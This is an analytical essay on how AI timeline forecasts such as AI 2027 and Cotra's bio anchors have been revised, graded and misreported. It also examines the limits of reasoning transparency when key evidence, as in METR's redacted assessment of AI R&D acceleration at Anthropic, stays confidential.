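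Comparing each forecaster's median with his own earlier median gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years. Someone who compared the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's 2035 would wrongly report a delay of seven or eight years.

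The project accepted part of the blame. It had not prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely years, so journalists would have had trouble finding the right numbers to compare. It also said the changes had confused other readers. The mix-up over whose dates were shown is harder to excuse, since the explanation was on the page, but the project still changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters. That should reduce this mistake, because he is the forecaster the newspapers were writing about, but visitors may still take the first date they see as the whole team's forecast.

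The project compiled this list itself and included only articles it thought were wrong, so the list cannot show how common such misreadings are. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The case still resembles the population experiment, because people used the number in front of them despite the explanation in the text of what it was.

Forecasters may do better to put such distinctions in the announcement. Gustafson and Rice, reviewing research on scientific uncertainty, report that caveats in press releases lead to more caveats in news coverage, though journalists still sometimes misrepresent uncertainty. Here, one line giving each forecaster's old and new medians would have let a hurried reporter make the right comparison.

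### Do these results apply to officials and funders?

Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public answering online, often for a dollar or two and a small bonus. Officials and funders have more at stake, more time and often staff who can read a model closely. They can also question the forecaster, which no participant could do.

Anchoring is the result most likely to apply to officials. Cain cites research in which property professionals' valuations moved with the asking price, and another study in which judges set bail closest to the prosecutor's recommendation. Both groups have experience and reasons to be careful, so an official who first hears "2027" is likely to be influenced by it even after learning that it was only the most likely year.

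Eriksson's result may also apply to many officials, since his participants all had postgraduate degrees and the equation impressed those from the social sciences, among others. A funder with technical staff has some protection if those staff read the equations and their judgment reaches the decision-maker.

The reassuring results about trust are less certain to apply to AI forecasts. The ranges that people saw came from official statistics, published studies, betting odds or models based on past data, and most were fairly narrow. AI forecasters often set their ranges by judgement, and these can be very wide. Lifland gave a range of one month to 1,200 years for a single parameter. Gaertig and Simmons limit their conclusion to "reasonably-sized" ranges. Readers may also react differently when the source is a small group of outsiders instead of a national statistics office.

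These experiments also tested only part of reasoning transparency. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, such as a range around a number, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it, and they studied only the direct kind. Muehlhauser's guidelines depend heavily on the indirect kind, since authors who follow them say whether a claim rests on careful study or a vague impression. Readers might respond more sensibly to that information than to a range, or they might ignore it as the students ignored warnings about the population figures.

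Researchers could test this by giving officials and grant-makers who use AI forecasts several short-range forecasts whose outcomes are already known, but not to them. Some would contain a planted mistake like the interpolation bug in the *AI 2027* model. Half of the participants would see only the forecasts, and half would also see the reasoning, sources and code. If openness works as its defenders hope, the second group should trust the sound forecasts more and the faulty ones less than the first group does. If the second group trusts both more, that would support the critics.

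## Have forecasts that show their reasoning been accurate?

Few people check a weather service's equations before taking an umbrella, because they know how often it has been right. For this purpose, its record is more useful than its staff's degrees or published code. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence for the same reason, and a good record could let readers of AI forecasts avoid having to judge the author or the argument.

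AGI will arrive once, if at all, and a single event reveals little about who forecast it well. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2030, another gives 30%, and a reader finds them equally credible. If AGI arrives by then, Goldman's ratio is 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, so the reader should now think there is a 70% chance that the first forecaster had the better estimate. That is a modest gain from 50% after several years, and it comes too late to be useful.

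Forecasters can build a record faster on short-range questions, such as those in tournaments. According to *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, nearly all tournaments ask at least 30 questions, because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters statistically, and few people can spend ten hours on each. A tournament record therefore reflects quick judgement on many small questions, not the long work on one large question that goes into a report like Cotra's.

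Records of long-range forecasts are rare. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would shift. Unlike AI progress, these are things that seldom change, and Tetlock and colleagues chose them for that reason, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

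### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most long-range forecasts because it describes events month by month from 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation six months later, in October, which is a pace of about a third.

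In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, what took 21 months in the story would take 32 months in reality, which moves the start of its takeoff from January 2027 to late 2027. The estimate depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories first gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the second method was worse and used the lower numbers.

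The accuracy of *AI 2027* varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. METR's time horizons at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the *AI 2027* website. The lower figure is the fair one for judging the forecast that most of the public saw.

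The worst result was for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which matters most to the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this measure had reached only 17% of the prediction, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. Part of the shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI company revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

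The overall figure rose to about 75% in July 2026 and to a range of 70–90% in August. By then Lifland and colleagues had dropped some older predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was the SWE-bench miss, so the rise reflects both faster progress and a change in what they counted. They judged the story's section on early 2026, about coding automation, very accurate and its section on mid-2026 more of a miss. China had not merged its AI projects as the story described, and the leading American companies did not yet deserve the security rating it gave them.

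The people who wrote the predictions decided which ones to count, how to average them and, for quantities such as the research speed-up, what the true answer was. They published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so an outsider could regrade them. To their credit, they also reported unflattering figures and chose a lower average when a higher one was available.

The pace of progress relative to the scenario also doesn't measure how accurate anyone's probabilities were. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten described it as something like an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that the team thought slower progress was considerably more likely than faster. The team should therefore have expected reality to run somewhat behind it. In November 2026, though, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's new figures that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.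 If they are right, a measure closely related to the one furthest behind in February was ahead of the scenario nine months later.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, has a larger sample for the same year. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project jointly analysed the answers of the survey's 421 respondents. Most had some experience working on or studying AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their outlook was close to that of *AI 2027*, so their results are a fair test of it.

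| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 72% with OpenAI's o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
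| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median respondent forecast benchmarks well, with two forecasts almost exact and errors in both directions on the others. Real-world effects were harder to forecast. Although respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone, they underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated how much the public would worry. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

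Written reasons helped Epoch AI work out why the revenue forecasts were too low. The survey had given respondents an outdated revenue figure, when the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. But many who gave reasons expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, so the growth rate was the larger mistake. The explanations also exposed some carelessness, as a few people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.8, roughly the highest the test allows.

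### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 persuasion tournament allows a direct comparison of specialists with skilled generalists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions now have answers, and on those, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

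They did not do equally well on AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
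| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly nearer, but they too had thought each of these outcomes less likely than not. On clean energy, the superforecasters were nearer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy, so some of their advantage on AI may have come from a general optimism about new technology. There are too few questions to be sure.

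Individually, neither group's forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everybody's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This improvement is a better reason for a reader to look at several forecasters' numbers than any difference between the two groups.

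### Forecasts made years ahead

Cotra's median of about 2050 and Davidson's of about 2040 now look too late, mainly because both models used too low a growth rate for "effective compute", the computing power available for training an AI multiplied by improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two forecasters expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. They were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would become cheaper, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the figure was about 200%.

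Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve factors of ten. Covering it takes about 22 years with growth of 3.6 times a year, and a little under 12 years with growth of 10.7 times. Counting from 2020, the slower rate leads to the early 2040s and the faster to the early 2030s. The post *Takeoff speeds update* put Epoch AI's data into Davidson's full model and found that AI would be able to automate the whole economy around 2030, with a conservative scenario of 2035 and an aggressive one of 2026.

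Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She took her estimate mainly from one paper about image recognition, adjusted it towards slower progress, and said that many readers would want to change it. At least one critic pointed out the same weakness at the time. Her openness made the error quick to find and fix, and a corrected version of the model gives dates that still look reasonable six years on. But her openness did not make the published date more accurate, and the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now favour.

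People disagree about how much credit the rest deserves. Astral Codex Ten argues that the comparison with the brain, which it considers the hard part, held up because the most plausible of Cotra's yardsticks falls near their average. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating the computation needed for AGI, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Kokotajlo admired the model but replaced this estimate with his own.

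All of these verdicts compare old forecasts with newer forecasts. AGI has not arrived as of early December 2026, so even a forecast of 2050 is not yet wrong. Among older predictions that use computing power in this way, the only clear failure is that of the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds for 2028 since 2001. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record for the method, though neither of those two dates has arrived.

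The best evidence against Cotra's 2050 forecast may be that she had moved it to 2040 by 2022. In November, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### How two forecasters changed their minds

Few forecasters have left as full a record of their revisions as Kokotajlo and Lifland. The table gives the year by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Most entries come from a history that the AI Futures Project compiled in January 2026 from old posts, messages and survey answers.

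| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | no record |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
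| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) |

The early entries are rough. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 date from the 30% chance Kokotajlo gave a related event by 2040, and the November 2020 figure refers to a "point of no return" rather than AGI. The April 2026 dates come from applying the shift of about a year and a half in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which followed faster progress in coding than the team had expected.

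A forecaster who weighs the evidence properly should be about as likely to revise a forecast later as earlier. Lifland's first five revisions all went earlier, which would happen by chance about one time in 32, so he was probably too slow to accept the evidence. He has explained part of the reason. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety are prone to them, and in 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

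Kokotajlo made the largest change to his forecast before the end of 2020, and it has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since. This steadiness looks good now, but his long-held median of 2027 could still be wrong.

The revisions of 2025 are more puzzling. After April, both men moved their forecasts later as the team corrected and rebuilt its model, and each correction was justified. But in November 2026 the team expected an AI able to replace all human researchers to arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Lifland's median for the automated coder, a less demanding milestone, had been January 2030. If the new forecast is right, a year of better modelling took both men further from the truth. That can happen when a model contains several errors, because the one that gets fixed may have been offsetting another.

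### Do better explanations go with better forecasts?

The evidence so far concerns a few forecasters who happen to be open about their reasoning. Tournaments allow a broader test because participants write reasons alongside their forecasts. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to score such reasons and compared the scores with accuracy. One of its two studies covered 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the other covered the Good Judgment Project of 2010–15, the tournament team that identified the first superforecasters.

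Two features stood out, the use of a comparison class and dialectical complexity. A comparison class is a set of similar past cases. When forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile that summer, one speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, and another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Only the second forecaster gave a basis for a probability. Dialectical complexity means taking opposing considerations seriously instead of giving many reasons for one side.

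| Feature of the written reasons | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 | Correlation with accuracy, 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words such as "maybe" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, so readers who choose forecasters by how they write will often choose badly. In the larger study, hedging did not predict accuracy.

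The Good Judgment Project also included an experiment that comes close to testing the norm itself. In the project's fourth year, the organisers told some forecasters they would be judged on how well their reasons followed the training guidelines, and others that they would be judged on accuracy or on both. In Karvetski and colleagues' analysis of all four years, accountability for reasoning added about 21 words to each explanation but only 0.04 standard deviations to accuracy, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team.

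Forecasters' own descriptions of their reasoning were also unreliable. Some ticked a box when they had used a comparison class, but the ticks correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of what the same people had written. This supports Muehlhauser's preference for showing the basis for a claim over just vouching for it.

None of this shows whether publishing reasons makes a forecast more accurate, because everyone in the sample had written some. The questions also covered only weeks or months. Kokotajlo has said that *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario of his that he thinks has held up well, came almost entirely from intuition.

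### Benchmarks, takeoff and catastrophe

Nearly all the forecasts that have been scored concern benchmarks, money or computing power. The disputed part of *AI 2027* begins when AI takes over AI research, and no event has tested it yet. A good record on the scored questions may not carry over to that part. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Some people with long timelines expect fast progress on benchmarks but think benchmarks are a weaker guide to when AI will replace human workers. Ege Erdil is one, and his disagreement with Lifland is largely about this.

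The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks up to 2100, whether from AI or other threats. So neither the concerned experts nor the sceptical superforecasters can claim that the more accurate forecasters share their view. The next batch of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

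Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. In December 2025 he expected little evidence about takeoff during the following year, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than the value of any parameter. METR's figures arrived sooner than he expected, but they concern the start of an acceleration, not how far it will go.

Forecasters may also find it harder to extend their track records on benchmarks. Tasks that take a person weeks cost far more to build and time than tasks that take an hour, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up measuring time horizons by 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR on 20 November that the abilities most important for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Most forecasts scored so far were checked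 against public tests, but the forecasts that matter next concern how much faster AI companies are working, which outsiders can seldom observe.

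## What is left of the norm when the evidence is confidential?

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues named METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, published five days before, as the biggest single influence among many, though that report left out most of its best evidence. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest on the team, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one. By November everyone on the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

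### What METR could publish

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

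METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

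Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. Cotra, and Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, identify gaps behind each of the main conclusions.

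| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The benchmark estimate, its interval and the alternative analyses | A wide range of other evidence of acceleration |
| AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration | The guess, with a warning that it is very uncertain | METR's reasons for it |
| Nothing obvious will stop progress accelerating further | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

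The 80% figure is the hardest for an outsider to assess, because benchmark scores can show that progress sped up but not why. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Even the full evidence might not have settled the question, since METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

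### From an estimate to a date

Lifland and colleagues first turned METR's figures into a single number, a pace 1.7 times the historical one because of AI alone. Two simple calculations give similar results. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and taking 80% of the added speed gives 1.8. The logarithmic calculation gives about 1.2 if the true overall figure is 1.3, and about 2.4 if it is 3. The low end is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

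The team then used several methods to get from the current pace to a date for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing research directions) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report getting from AI | Mid-2028 |
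| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |

To get the earliest date, the team ran its existing model many times with different parameters, kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by the right amount in November 2026, and took their median. Even in Kokotajlo's version, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, so the filter relies on a small and unusual set of runs. If the acceleration comes from something the equations leave out, these runs match the speed-up but not its cause. The team could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong. When it also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

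Most of the other methods also depend on measurements of Anthropic by METR or the company's staff. Their rough agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than six independent studies would be. The team warned that the staff's reports might be too optimistic. It also said it had published quickly because the subject was urgent and might have made modelling errors. It thought these errors very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

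Cotra drew a different inference from METR's figure, and readers can follow her reasoning in full. She asked how much AI must be speeding up researchers if overall progress has doubled.

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.
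2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimate for today is about 10 times.

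She noted that this is close to the 12-times speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. The match is encouraging, but both numbers are for the same company, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Her result would also shorten Kokotajlo's August calculation, which started from a speed-up of 2. If the speed-up was 10 in November, the gain has to grow only from 9 to 19, a little over one doubling. At his rate of five months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive in about April 2027.

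### Private numbers before November

The August forecast had already used inputs that readers could not inspect, including the survey in which Anthropic staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times. A figure from seven months earlier was 1.25, so the gain above 1 had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to three and a half months because the newest model was unusually good for its date.

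In May, METR (2026) had reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on an earlier survey of this kind. It thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants in an unpublished document (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*), so an ordinary reader had little chance of finding these faults. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubted the later figure of 4, partly because respondents tended to be the heaviest users of AI.

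The other private input was an estimate by Greenblatt that AI was making research staff 1.7 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues gave the number, his name and a note that the figure for coding alone was presumably higher, but not his reasoning. Todd reported a similar estimate of 1.6 from Greenblatt and added that the AI Futures team had told him theirs was about the same. These estimates may not be fully independent, because Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Greenblatt on how fast the speed-up was doubling. Cotra also thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her post. When a small group of people who trust one another share private estimates, outsiders may be unable to tell how many separate judgements there were.

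Anthropic's August risk report shows what readers can lose when a company writes one version for the public and another for reviewers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

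The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its filing to go public, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Trade secrets cannot explain the public wording, because Anthropic could have admitted that it might already have passed the threshold without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

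### Access as a credential

A reader of the November forecast who thinks METR's figure is too high can still see which dates depend on it, repeat the conversion to 1.7 with another number, and question the filtering. But outsiders cannot examine METR's estimate as titotal examined the *AI 2027* model, because the data and the main reasons are not public. The forecasters rely on METR, and METR relies partly on Anthropic because, as Lorica notes, it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the full report and reasoned from the public one.

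Access to confidential evidence now largely serves the purpose that degrees and university posts serve in other fields. Readers use it to judge who was in a position to know, and an outsider cannot gain it by arguing well. But a university does not usually let the subject of a study choose who may study it, whereas Anthropic decided whom to admit and what they could publish, and METR will need the company's cooperation again. METR's right to report that evidence was missing is a real protection, but it doesn't let anyone check what the evidence showed.

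Some of Goldman's tests still help a reader decide how far to trust METR. According to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their conclusion is stronger evidence than the same conclusion from people who already believed it. Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson, that those who were surprised should ask why they had not believed the AI companies' earlier warnings. He also took METR to be implying that the benchmark estimate was only the part of its case it was allowed to share, and that the full case was stronger.

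Anthropic's interests are harder to correct for because they could bias the figure in either direction. A figure below 2 keeps the company under its own threshold, while a higher one might impress investors.

Private evidence also makes caveats easier to lose, because people who repeat the estimate have little else to describe. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. That sentence left out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range of 1.3 to 3. Two weeks after METR's report, Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, wrote that METR believed "almost all" of the acceleration came from AI, although METR had said perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

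METR and the forecasters did well by the standard of the 2017 guidelines, because both said plainly where evidence was missing. But when Karnofsky admitted that his view rested on undocumented conversations, he did not expect to convince anyone. Lifland and colleagues wanted to convince people, and wrote that if the superhuman researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. Readers can discount private evidence that is honestly labelled, and a government that discounts it may not act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to burdensome restrictions based on evidence that citizens cannot examine.

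### Secrecy and its remedies

Anthropic said that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." People who worry about a race between AI companies have reason to accept the redactions, because publishing the company's methods could speed up its rivals. The redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider cannot tell which passages it removed for safety and which for commercial advantage.

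Giving outside evaluators access has already helped. METR caught the miscounted survey answer and explained why "roughly two" was a better description than "not yet" two. Its May review also recommended changes that would reveal no secrets, including using a larger sample, grading answers more finely and publishing other early indicators of AI progress. It would help more if a second group saw the same evidence and wrote down its own estimate before reading METR's. The two groups could then disagree in public without revealing what they had seen. According to Brinsa, only "most" of the METR staff on the assessment endorsed the figure of about 2, so publishing each person's estimate would be an easy first step.

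The obvious alternative is to publish more of the evidence. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them as necessary to have a report at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors, but the officials would need independent specialists to interpret it, and the public would still have to trust their account.

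Companies could also disclose in stages, with evaluators seeing everything immediately, officials soon afterwards and the public once the information would no longer help a rival. AI methods become outdated quickly, so some of what Anthropic removed in November 2026 may be harmless to publish within a year or two. A promised release date would discourage evaluators from overstating what they had seen. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, even a one-year delay would be too long for anyone deciding whether to slow AI development. In the meantime, evaluators could use the confidential data to predict how the next few public models will score, and publish the predictions before those models come out.
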